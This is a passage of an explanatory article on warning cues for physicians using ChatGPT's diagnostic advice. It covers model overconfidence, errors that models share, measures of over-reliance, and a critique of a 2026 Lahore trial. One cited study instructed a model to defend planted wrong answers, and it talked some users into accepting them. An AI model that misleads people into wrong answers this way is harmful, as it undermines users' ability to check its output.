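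### When the model rates its own advice

GPT-5.1 helped to rate recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and models can be more confident in answers presented as their own. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) a multiple-choice question with an answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The same answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. When the models gave a percentage, they were on average 18 points more confident when the answer appeared as their own reply. The gap ranged from 1.5 to 35 points across models.

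An 18-point inflation in one of three ratings raises the mean by six points, enough to move a recommendation from 76 to 82 and change its light from red to orange. But the inflation depends on where the answer appears in the conversation, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose presenting the answer as the user's text to reduce the overconfidence. If the Lahore team pasted the recommendations into a new conversation with each rater, GPT-5.1 may have shown little of this bias. It could still have missed a mistake, because a model that gets a fact wrong when it writes the advice will probably get it wrong again when it rates the advice.

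### Errors that models share

The Lahore team used raters from three companies so that the signal wouldn't depend on one badly calibrated model. Averaging helps if the models err in different directions, but if all three ratings are nine points too high, the mean will also be nine points too high.

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models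 was right on 84.3% of the questions, though at least one model was right on 98.4%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined the three families that the Lahore team used, though with different models. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. If three raters have equally large errors and every pair correlates at 0.77, the error variance of their mean is

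(1 + 2 × 0.77) ÷ 3 = 0.85

of a single rater's. Averaging removes 15% of the variance, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Forecasting probably exaggerates the problem, because a surprising event catches out everyone who had the same information. But shared errors also appear where the answer is already settled. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judging the same items provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

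Choosing raters from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the chance that two models both accept a false claim:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims. Both then accept 1% of them if their errors are independent, 3.3% if the correlation is 0.26, and 4.2% if it is 0.36.

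Those two correlations come from the study, which covered 15 open-weight models. The first is the average for pairs of models from the same family, and the second is the average for pairs from different families. Both were measured with simple classifiers, called probes, that read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a different kind of probe, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families brought no benefit. More accurate raters would help more. In the example, if each model accepts 5% of false claims instead of 10%, the share that both accept falls to 2.0%, even with a correlation of 0.36.

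Shared errors matter most when ChatGPT itself made the mistake in the recommendation. The other raters may then make the same mistake and rate the advice highly, so the physician gets no warning. But there is no particular reason why Claude, Gemini or GPT-5.1 would share a mistake that a researcher planted, so the case cue may have caught more errors in the trial than it would in ordinary use.

### Other ways to produce a case cue

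Asking models for a rating is easy and works with any commercial model, but designers have other options.

**Token probabilities.** A language model writes by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). A 95% probability for "myasthenia" indicates less uncertainty than 40% for "myasthenia" and 35% for "amyotrophic". *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that these probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence does. Small models often state near-total confidence whether or not they are right. But companies often withhold the probabilities, and the training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant makes them less reliable. In Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, that training raised the average gap between probability and accuracy by about 13 percentage points, and the chat format added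 nearly three more. A low probability can also reflect a choice between two names for the same disease.

**Agreement among repeated samples.** The software asks the same question many times and measures how often the model gives its most common answer. This works without access to the model's internals, but it takes more computation and misses errors that the model makes consistently. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed runs by 53 people in a graduate computing course, who drew 50 answers to each question. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the runs, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those runs. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini gave less consistent answers and was slightly more accurate. In a comparison on 50 of these questions, agreement tracked correctness a little better than stated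 confidence did, but the sample was too small to establish which signal is better.

Another test checks consistency by asking a model about a claim and its opposite. A model that accepts both "x is greater than y" and "x is less than y" must be wrong about at least one, and the software can detect the error without knowing the correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues used such pairs to find errors that two models shared. The method can't catch a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent.

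**Internal activity.** Gorbett and colleagues also trained detectors on the models' internal activity to find false claims among those that two models both accepted. The best supervised detector had an AUROC of 0.82 on data like its training data, but only 0.64 to 0.66 on new datasets. A hospital would have to test such a detector on its own cases before relying on it.

**Predicted edits.** If a company has records of how people corrected earlier drafts, it can train a model to predict which words the next user will change, and highlight those. But the records contain only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so the highlights will tend to miss the errors that automation bias leads users to overlook.

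**Retrieval checks** use software to split a recommendation into separate statements and look for support for each in the patient's record or the medical literature. In the myasthenia case from the 2025 trial, such a check could have flagged the sentence about the made-up electromyogram. It would be less likely to catch a wrong conclusion drawn from real findings, because it would find support for each finding.

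These signals have different weaknesses, which is a reason to combine them. A retrieval check compares the text with the patient's record, so it can catch a made-up test result even if every rater finds the recommendation convincing.

### What the user sees

A designer who has good numbers must still decide how to present them. "ChatGPT is right 80% of the time" and "ChatGPT is wrong in about 1 of every 5 cases" contain the same information, but the second gives the error rate directly, so the reader doesn't have to subtract. To give a frequency, the designer also has to specify what was counted. A physician who reads "wrong on 20 of 100 exam questions" can see that the figure isn't about patients like hers, which she couldn't tell from "80% accurate". For a single recommendation, the wording might be "of 100 recommendations with this rating, about 75 were right", if someone has collected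 that data.

The number beside the Lahore team's traffic light shows differences that the color hides, such as the one between 80 and 98, which are both orange. It also helps physicians who can't easily tell red from green. But a figure such as 78.3% looks more precise than three models' guesses justify, and a difference of two points can change the color even when it means little.

Every recommendation in the trial had a light, including those that seemed safe. A display could instead flag only the doubtful ones. A green light gives the physician a reason to save her effort for other cases, but it may also lead her to skip a check. If the color reassures her, a wrong answer with a green light is worse than one with no light. The strict condition for green limits this risk by making green rare, but it also gives most of the better recommendations an orange light, which does little to help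 her decide what to check.

The traffic light applies to the recommendation as a whole. In the myasthenia case, a red light would prompt the physician to look again without showing her where the problem is. Highlighting the sentence about the electromyogram would show her, though she might then read the other sentences less carefully.

A cue's placement and timing determine which decisions it can affect. In the trial, both cues appeared only when a physician opened the panel, so they could influence her decision to consult ChatGPT for a vignette only through what she had seen on earlier ones. The accuracy figure was above the recommendation to give her realistic expectations before she read it. The light was next to the advice, where it was easy to notice, but by the time she acted on the light she might already have the suggested diagnosis in mind. A designer could show the light first and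 reveal the text after a click, or ask for the physician's own diagnosis before showing either. Both changes would add a step to every case, including the many in which the advice is right.

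## How do researchers measure whether people check model output?

Most studies of AI advice record the user's final answer, which shows whether she agreed with the model but not whether she checked its output. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review studies of people using AI models that can give wrong answers. They distinguish skepticism, verification and reliance, where reliance means that the model's response affects the decision. They also distinguish attempting a check from succeeding at one, since a person can look for an error and not find it.

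A trial that scores only diagnoses doesn't measure whether physicians checked the recommendation. In the 2025 Lahore trial, one deliberately wrong recommendation gave ALS as the diagnosis for a patient with myasthenia gravis. Three hypothetical physicians might respond to it in different ways. The first is in a hurry and enters ALS without checking, though she thinks it looks odd. The second rereads the vignette, decides that the weakness and trouble swallowing both fit ALS, and enters it too. The third never accepts a diagnosis from a computer and enters her own first guess, myasthenia, without rereading anything. The trial would count only the third physician as a success, though she would have rejected a correct recommendation just as quickly.

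Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies in a table, all of which examine reliance. Six also examine verification and two examine skepticism, but none examines all three. Even the two coded for skepticism recorded outcomes such as disagreement with the AI or the accuracy of a purchase decision. Researchers usually design a cue to make people doubt or check, see that the final answers have changed, and assume that doubting or checking was the reason.

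### Measuring reliance from people's answers

The simplest measure is agreement with wrong advice, the percentage of the model's wrong answers that people submit as their own. It overstates the model's influence, because some people would have given the same wrong answer without help. If a question has only two possible answers, someone who ignores the advice and guesses will agree with it half the time.

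A two-stage design deals with this. People answer alone, see the advice and answer again, so researchers can see who changed their mind. For numerical estimates, they can then calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the AI's. If a pathologist first estimates 20% tumor cells, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she kept her own estimate, and 1 means she adopted the AI's. The measure can give extreme values when the first estimate is close to the advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) mention a participant whose estimate went from 600 to 4,480 after advice of 544, which gives a weight of −69.3. The weight also doesn't show whether moving toward the advice was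 a good idea.

For diagnoses and other choices, Bo and colleagues adapted formulas from earlier work and used them in an experiment on language-model advice. The formulas count only cases in which the person's first answer differs from the advice, because if the two match, nobody can tell whether she relied on the model. Advice counts as good if it would improve her answer and bad otherwise.

relative reliance on the model = good advice taken ÷ all good advice

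relative self-reliance = bad advice rejected ÷ all bad advice

appropriate reliance ratio = relative reliance on the model ÷ (1 − relative self-reliance)

The ratio compares how often people take good advice with how often they take bad advice. A ratio of 1 means they take both equally often, so their choices don't depend on whether the model is right.

Suppose that physicians are choosing between two diagnoses and disagree with the model on 200 cases, and that each is right in 100. Without a cue, the physicians accept 80 of the 100 good recommendations and reject 60 of the 100 bad ones, for 140 correct diagnoses. A cue then makes them more suspicious of every recommendation. They accept only 60 good recommendations but reject 80 bad ones, again for 140 correct diagnoses. Over-reliance has fallen from 40 cases to 20, and under-reliance has risen from 20 to 40.

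Researchers who reported only the first change could truthfully say that the cue halved over-reliance. The combined ratio would also look better, rising from 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 to 0.6 ÷ 0.2 = 3, although the decisions are no better. It is safer to report the two shares separately, along with the number of correct decisions.

The two changes cancel out only because good and bad advice were equally common. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The AI correctly disagreed with the person in 21% of cases and incorrectly disagreed in 13%. With that mix, the same rise in suspicion would lead to 16 fewer correct decisions per 1,000 cases.

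In an experiment with many planted errors, participants score better if they are more suspicious of the model. Half of the recommendations were wrong for one group in the 2025 Lahore trial. If physicians would be right 75% of the time on their own, about three-quarters of their disagreements with the model in such a group involve bad advice. The same shift then raises the share of correct decisions in those disagreements from 65% to 75%. A cue can therefore improve scores in such a trial without helping anyone recognize an error.

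Counting correct decisions also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If following bad advice does three times as much harm as rejecting good advice, the suspicious physicians in the example cause less harm (100 units instead of 140).

Researchers don't agree on terms either. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) compares three schemes for classifying reliance and finds little research on whether they are valid across fields. When a person replaces a wrong answer with the model's right one, the three schemes label it "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance".

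### Better judgment or more suspicion?

Signal detection theory offers a way to tell these apart. Suppose that each recommendation gives a physician some impression of how sound it is, and that she accepts it if it seems sound enough. Right recommendations seem sounder on average, but some wrong ones seem sounder than some right ones. Her discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Her criterion, c, is how sound a recommendation has to seem before she accepts it. If she accepts a share R of the right recommendations and a share W of the wrong ones, and her impressions of both kinds vary equally, then

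d′ = z(R) − z(W)

c = −½ × [z(R) + z(W)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. The value of c is positive when she leans toward rejecting advice and negative when she leans toward accepting it. The table applies this to the 200 disagreements and adds a better cue, which helps physicians reject bad advice without making them reject any more good advice.

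| | Good advice taken | Bad advice taken | Correct decisions | Ratio | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 140 | 2 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| Cue that makes people suspicious | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 140 | 3 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Cue that helps them spot errors | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 160 | 4 | 1.68 | 0 |

The suspicious physicians have a stricter criterion but the same discrimination as before. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual measures, accuracy and agreement, can't reveal such a shift in how much evidence people demand. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a criterion too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. On that view, a user sometimes needs a stricter criterion, but any warning that frightened her enough could produce one.

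These measures need plenty of data. If a physician sees three wrong recommendations and rejects them all, W is 0 and d′ is infinite. The standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of wrong recommendations accepted and 1 to the total, which makes W 0.5 ÷ 4, or 12.5%. Researchers can then calculate d′, but three recommendations still provide very little information about one physician.

If most AI advice is right, people can score better on a measure of appropriate reliance just by accepting more of it. In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised the study's measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, which was not a significant difference, and the study found no sign that the effect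 of explanations depended on whether the advice was right.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, make a similar separation by measuring how many correct decisions each kind of mistake loses. They compare a real user with two ideal users who choose the best occasions to follow the model. The first follows it as often as the real user does, and the second follows it as often as she likes. Suppose the real user gets 140 decisions right, the first ideal user gets 160, and the second gets 170. The real user loses 10 correct decisions by relying on the model too much or too little overall, and 20 by choosing the wrong occasions. An accuracy cue seems best suited to reducing the first loss, and a case-specific warning to reducing the second.

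Berger and colleagues also measured how well people choose. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, people switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and mostly stuck with their own answers. (Some of the datasets showed people the AI's confidence, so this isn't purely a measure of behavior without cues.)

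That looks like the opposite of automation bias. The order of events may explain part of the difference, because people who have already committed to an answer have a reason to defend it. Bo and colleagues chose the two-stage design partly because showing the advice alongside the question can artificially inflate over-reliance. But many physicians will read ChatGPT's recommendation before forming their own diagnosis, and the two-stage design may underestimate their over-reliance.

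### Watching people check

None of these formulas distinguishes the careful physician from the hurried one, because both submit ALS. To see the difference, researchers have to record what people do before they answer.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, logged the clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting of 77 people who worked with a language model on three kinds of task. The researchers had planted errors in the model's output: a wrong ranking of survival items for a quiz, 11 altered facts in an article summary and 20 false claims about a trip to Copenhagen. They then used software to group similar stretches of activity and looked for groups whose members had let unusually many or few errors through.

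People who over-relied less on the model tended to read the task closely at the start, edit what they pasted, and consult the model's answer once before working on their own. In the trip task, they copied and pasted one to three times a minute, while people who over-relied more did so five or six times. The second group also went back to the model's answer for each quiz item and scrolled quickly through the article before pasting in large blocks of text.

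The fifth pattern is the most relevant to cues. Nine people in the quiz paused for a long time, typed follow-up questions to the model, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and then accepted its wrong ranking anyway. One said the model had convinced them. These people were skeptical, but they questioned the same model that had made the error, and the researchers had told it to stand by its answers. A cue that led more people to do this would increase skepticism without leading to any useful verification.

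The logs show which habits are correlated with over-reliance, but not whether the habits cause it. Each task had a 15-minute limit, and someone short of time may paste whole paragraphs without trusting them much. Someone who scrolls may be reading carefully or just looking for the end of the page. Asking people what they are thinking would help, but it can change what they do. In pilot tests, participants asked to think aloud either fell silent or found the task harder. A question such as "How likely is this answer to be wrong?" might itself act as a warning.

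Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, logged checking more directly. Their 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions using prewritten model responses, half of which were wrong. They could click on links in the response or search the web in a panel beside it. One display of the model's uncertainty raised agreement with the model without significantly reducing checking, while another reduced checking without raising agreement. This suggests that agreement is a poor measure of whether people check.

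A record of checks doesn't show whether they worked. One participant described checking carefully with web searches and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right.

### What people do without a cue

Researchers can estimate how often people question a model unprompted by studying real conversations. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analyzed 489,283 pairs of a model's answer and the user's next message, from two public collections. In 368,644 of them, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A language model classified these replies as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?"), or challenging it by disputing it or offering a correction. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies.

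Just after accepting one answer, users checked the next one 8.2% of the time and challenged it 10.1% of the time. After checking an answer, they checked the next one 21.9% of the time. Most of that difference in checking rates arises because users question answers far more in some conversations than in others. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most skeptical tenth checked or challenged answers about 71% of the time or more.

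The 28.7% doesn't measure how often people verified answers. Someone who looks up the answer in a textbook and then carries on chatting counts as accepting it, and someone who stops after the last answer isn't counted at all. Biswas and Lin also didn't establish which answers were right. Users often had little to inspect. While 31.9% of the answers contained language that appealed to research, experts or some other authority, only 1.33% included a web address.

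People don't open sources very often, even when they have them. In a user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), participants hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time on every chatbot tested. Rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. People report being more diligent when asked. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verify what a model tells them, 51% said they do so selectively and 11% said they never do. The two studies involved different people doing different things, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated, but it is a good reason to prefer logs to questionnaires.

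The selective checkers said they looked into answers that seemed strange or unclear, or that mattered a lot. The best evidence on whether people check the answers that need checking comes from the group without a cue in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment. For each question, participants had an estimated 56% chance of clicking a link and a 34% chance of searching the web. These rates are high, probably because the search panel was on the same screen and the questions were about health. Participants agreed with 83% of the correct answers and 52% of the wrong ones. Each question had only two options, so they did no better than chance when the answer was wrong. How much they checked also didn't differ significantly between correct and wrong answers. A case cue is supposed to create that difference, so a study that reports only total checks can't show whether the cue worked.

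## What did the physician trial of both cues together find?

Physicians who saw both cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians who saw ChatGPT's recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points; P = 0.016). Qazi and five colleagues posted this result on June 2, 2026, in the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The result is reasonable evidence that the cues improved physicians' answers in the test, but much weaker evidence that the physicians checked the recommendations more carefully.

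All 72 physicians had taken a course on using language models. The required minimum was 10 hours, half the length of the course in the 2025 trial. Each physician had about 75 minutes to complete six vignettes, adapted from real cases, under supervision. They could open ChatGPT-5.1's recommendation for each vignette or ignore it. In both arms, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors, so the arms differed only in whether the panel showed the cues.

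The team explained in the registry entry that it expected physicians to accept AI advice too easily because of time pressure, fatigue, payment systems that reward speed, and a tendency to leave the thinking and the responsibility to the software. It intended the accuracy figure to make clear that the model could be wrong, the red light to prompt closer scrutiny, and the orange light to keep physicians from relaxing. It randomized the order of the vignettes so that nobody could spot a pattern in the errors.

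In a talk announced in March, while the trial was still running, Qazi described the purpose of the nudge as recalibrating physicians' trust. That should mean more scrutiny of bad advice and less of good advice. But the trial's abstract gives only the overall difference between the arms. It doesn't report separate results for flawed and sound recommendations, for each color of light or for the top-choice diagnosis, nor does it report how often physicians opened the panel or how long they spent. In the preprint's data statement, the researchers promise to release anonymized participant data when a journal publishes the paper, which would let others work out some of these results.

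### What a higher score means

Reviewers scored each answer against an expert rubric without knowing which arm it came from. According to the version of the registry entry on Syfrah, a physician gets one point for each of three plausible diagnoses, more points for correctly listing findings that support or oppose each one, and up to three points for next steps. Her top choice gets 18 points if it is the most accurate diagnosis and 9 if it is only reasonable. If supporting and opposing findings are worth one point each per diagnosis, a perfect score is 30, and the top choice makes up 60% of it.

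On that assumption, a gain of 7.6% is about 2.3 points per vignette, or 13.7 points over six vignettes. Replacing a wrong top choice with the best one adds 18 points. If the whole gain came from such replacements, the cues produced about three extra correct diagnoses for every four physicians. The confidence interval runs from one extra correct diagnosis for every seven physicians to about 1.4 per physician. If the planted diagnoses were plausible enough to earn half credit, these estimates of extra correct diagnoses would double.

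A correct diagnosis doesn't show that a physician checked the AI's suggestion. After a red light, she may reread the vignette or reject the suggestion without rereading, and after two or three red lights she may stop opening the panel.

The rubric could help show whether physicians reread the vignette or simply rejected the AI's recommendation, because a physician who reread the vignette would probably list more findings against the wrong diagnosis. If the cues raised only the score for the top choice, simple rejection would be more likely. Records of how long physicians spent on each vignette after opening the panel would be better evidence.

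### Did the cues help with flawed advice, sound advice or both?

Half of the recommendations were flawed, so the overall gain is the average of the gains on flawed and sound recommendations, and those two gains must add up to 15.2 points. If the cues made no difference when the advice was sound, physicians did about 15 points better on the three vignettes with flawed advice. Other combinations would produce the same overall result but very different average gains where the model makes fewer mistakes. The last column of this table shows the average gain if only one recommendation in ten is flawed.

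| Change with sound advice | Change with flawed advice | Average in the trial | Average if 10% of advice is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5.0 | +10.2 | +7.6 | +5.5 |
| 0 | +15.2 | +7.6 | +1.5 |
| −5.0 | +20.2 | +7.6 | −2.5 |

The pattern in the first row could occur if orange and green lights reassured physicians about sound advice they would otherwise have rejected. In the last row, the cues make physicians suspicious of all advice, which would do more harm than good if fewer than about 20% of the recommendations were flawed.

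Other research on physicians shows that an improvement in overall accuracy can hide greater reliance on wrong advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with a model's help. When the model was right and they had disagreed with it, they switched to its answer 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% of the time with one. But when the model was wrong, they resisted its advice 92% of the time without a supporting citation and only 35% of the time with one. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some of the difference may reflect how convincing the answers were apart from their citations.

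The 7.6-point gain also includes vignettes for which physicians never opened the panel and so never saw the cues. If they opened it for 70% of the vignettes in both arms, and the cues had no effect on the rest, the average gain would be about 11 points where physicians saw the cues.

### A nudge or a second opinion?

The traffic light prompts the physician to pay attention and also summarizes three models' assessments of the recommendation. Physicians in the control arm didn't have this extra diagnostic information, which could explain some or all of the gain.

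Physicians could achieve a gain of this size simply by obeying the light. Suppose physicians without cues copy a flawed diagnosis 40% of the time and are right 75% of the time when they rely on their own judgment. They will diagnose 45% of the flawed vignettes correctly. Now suppose every flawed recommendation has a red light and physicians with cues discard all red recommendations. They will diagnose 75% correctly, without reading any more closely. Under the 30-point version of the rubric, that difference adds 18 points to the average score on flawed vignettes, slightly more than the 15 points calculated above.

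Research on second opinions gives a reason to worry that a red light could lead physicians to reject good advice, though the light is less than a full second opinion because it doesn't name another diagnosis. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) describes three preregistered experiments on decisions made with AI assistance. When a second opinion always appeared with the AI's recommendation, people relied less on wrong advice but also rejected more good advice, whether the second opinion came from another person or another AI model. When people could choose when to ask for a peer's opinion, over-reliance sometimes fell without a rise in under-reliance. The Lahore team's light resembles the second opinions that always appeared, because physicians saw it every time they opened the panel.

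A second opinion from a model can also improve diagnosis without a traffic light. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs. However, physicians working with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

A similar comparison would be useful for the cues, using software that hides every recommendation that would get a red light. If physicians with this software did as well as physicians who saw the red lights, the gain wouldn't depend on physicians deciding when to look more closely.

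The reason for the gain matters to designers, though a hospital that only wants fewer wrong diagnoses may not care about it. If the light works by directing attention, designers should make it clearer and place it better, and if it works by supplying information, they should find more accurate raters. The trial's abstract presents the cues as a way "to preserve clinical judgment". That fits a physician who returns to the evidence, but one who drops ChatGPT's advice because three other models rated it low is still deferring to software.

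Physicians who saw a red light on an early vignette may also have guessed that the researchers had planted errors, and become suspicious of every later recommendation. Because the vignettes came in random order, researchers could test this by taking one with sound advice and comparing physicians who reached it before their first red light with those who reached it afterward. If the second group rejected the advice more often, the red light also affected how physicians responded to other recommendations.

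### Planted errors and natural ones

The trial's errors may have been unusually easy for the three raters to detect, partly because they were added by hand, whereas models tend to share their natural mistakes. A person who alters a sound recommendation can also leave signs of the change, such as a test result that isn't in the vignette or a conclusion that doesn't fit the reasoning before it.

However, some evidence suggests that models can detect one another's natural errors. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled 825 utterances that experts had also labeled. The majority label was less accurate when the models disagreed more. These models are similar to the ones that rated the Lahore recommendations, so the Lahore ratings probably contain information about which cases are hard. But the labeling task wasn't medical, and the Lahore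 team used average confidence instead of disagreement.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) looked at questions on which the model Qwen2.5-14B kept giving the same wrong answer. Llama3.1-70B, a larger model from another company, consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Ding found a less encouraging pattern on 46 difficult science questions, where all four models tested got six of them wrong. In one comparison, a GPT model and a Claude model were both wrong on 12 questions, and both usually repeated their wrong answers when asked again. Averaging the confidence of such models would give little warning of these errors.

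If the raters flagged all three planted errors but would flag only 60% of natural ones, a 15-point gain on flawed advice would shrink to about nine points. This assumes physicians treat an unflagged error as they would without cues, but they might trust it more. The abstract doesn't include the color of the light for each recommendation, so some of the three planted errors may not have received a red light.

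### How solid is the 7.6-point difference?

The lower end of the interval is 1.4 points, which is too small to matter much. At this level of precision, a measured difference below about 6.3 points would not have been statistically significant. If the true effect were four points, a trial with the same precision would find a significant gain only about a quarter of the time, and each time it would overestimate the effect by more than half. A larger trial may therefore find a smaller gain, even if the cues work.

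The 72 physicians would have produced 432 answers if everyone finished, but six answers from one person are not six independent pieces of evidence. A physician who is good at diagnosis will tend to do well on all of them. The registry entry planned a comparison by case, and the abstract leaves out how the team allowed for this. A standard method, a mixed-effects model, can do so, and the reported interval may already include the adjustment. If it doesn't, the variance is too small by a factor of

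1 + (6 − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the correlation between answers from the same physician. With a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.5, and the corrected interval would just reach zero.

The team also planned for 50 participants, according to the registry entry, but the trial included 72. Recruiting more people makes the result more precise and isn't a fault in itself. It would be a problem if the team had looked at the results after 50 physicians and continued because they were not yet significant. Testing at 50 and again at 72 raises the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 7.5%. Nothing in the abstract or the registry entry suggests this happened. The preprint appeared a month before the planned end of data collection, so recruitment may have gone faster than expected.

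The trial had only three planted errors, and adding more physicians wouldn't fix that. If one error became obvious once a red light drew attention to it, that vignette alone could account for much of the gain. Comparisons between colors have the same weakness, because each color covers only a few vignettes, which also differ in difficulty.

The team planned to test whether the effect depends on physicians' experience, gender and earlier use of language models, but the trial is too small for that. If half of the participants were experienced, the effect of the cues would have to differ by about 12.5 points between experienced and inexperienced physicians for the difference to be statistically significant, which is more than the average effect.

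### Did the cues undo half of the harm?

The 2026 trial had no arm with error-free advice, so it didn't measure how much the errors lowered scores or what share of that loss the cues prevented. In the 2025 trial, physicians who received some flawed advice scored 14 points lower than those who received none. If the loss without cues was the same in the 2026 trial, the 7.6-point gain from the cues would equal about half of it. The gain would equal nearly all of an eight-point loss, but less than a third of a 25-point loss. Some of the gain may also have come from vignettes with sound advice, where there were no errors to lower scores.

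The two trials' scores may not be comparable point for point. The 2025 plan registered by Lahore University of Management Sciences gave two points for the best top-choice diagnosis. A perfect answer, with three diagnoses, one finding for and one against each, and three next steps, was worth 23 points, so the top choice made up about 9% of the score. If the team kept to that plan, correcting the same wrong diagnosis counted for nearly seven times as much in 2026. The trials also used different versions of ChatGPT and required different amounts of training.

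To measure how much harm the cues undo, researchers would have to give a third group the same vignettes with error-free advice and no cues, then score everyone with the same rubric.

### A trial that would separate the cues

The Lahore team tested both cues together, so its result doesn't show whether either would work alone. A four-arm trial could test this by showing one group no cue, one only the accuracy figure, one only the light and rating, and one both. The light should follow the same color rule in both groups that see it, even when the accuracy figure is hidden, because otherwise the trial would compare two different case cues.

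Let N be the average score with no cue, A with the accuracy cue, C with the case cue and B with both. Then:

average effect of the accuracy cue = ½ × [(A − N) + (B − C)]

average effect of the case cue = ½ × [(C − N) + (B − A)]

extra effect of combining them = B − A − C + N

Suppose the scores are 70 with neither cue, 71 with the accuracy cue alone, 76 with the case cue alone and 77.6 with both. Both cues together again add 7.6 points, but the case cue adds 6.3 on average and the accuracy cue only 1.3. The combined gain is 0.6 points more than the sum of what each cue adds alone. A designer might then leave out the accuracy figure, but the existing trial gives no grounds for doing so.

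Such a trial would have to be much larger. If scores vary as much as they did in 2026, it would need about 400 physicians to have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of 3.8 points from either cue (half the gain in the Lahore trial). Measuring the extra effect of the combination with the same precision would take four times as many.

The researchers should also use mistakes that ChatGPT made on its own, report flawed and sound advice separately, and record what physicians do after opening the panel. Even then, the four arms wouldn't separate the effect of the nudge from that of the second opinion, because the light would still show the raters' judgment. Another group could read that judgment in a plain sentence without color, such as "Three other models rated this recommendation 45 out of 100 on average". A further group could see lights in random colors, as long as the researchers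 explained the deception afterward. If the plain sentence worked as well as the light, most of the effect would come from the information. If random red lights made physicians reread vignettes and catch errors that happened to be there, the color would have an effect of its own.

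## Does telling people how accurate a model is change how they check it?

The Lahore trial can't isolate the effect of the accuracy figure. Other researchers have tested such figures alone, though mostly with simpler models and members of the public, and they usually recorded whether people followed the model, not whether they checked it. In most of these experiments, people who saw a figure followed or trusted the model at least as much as people who didn't.

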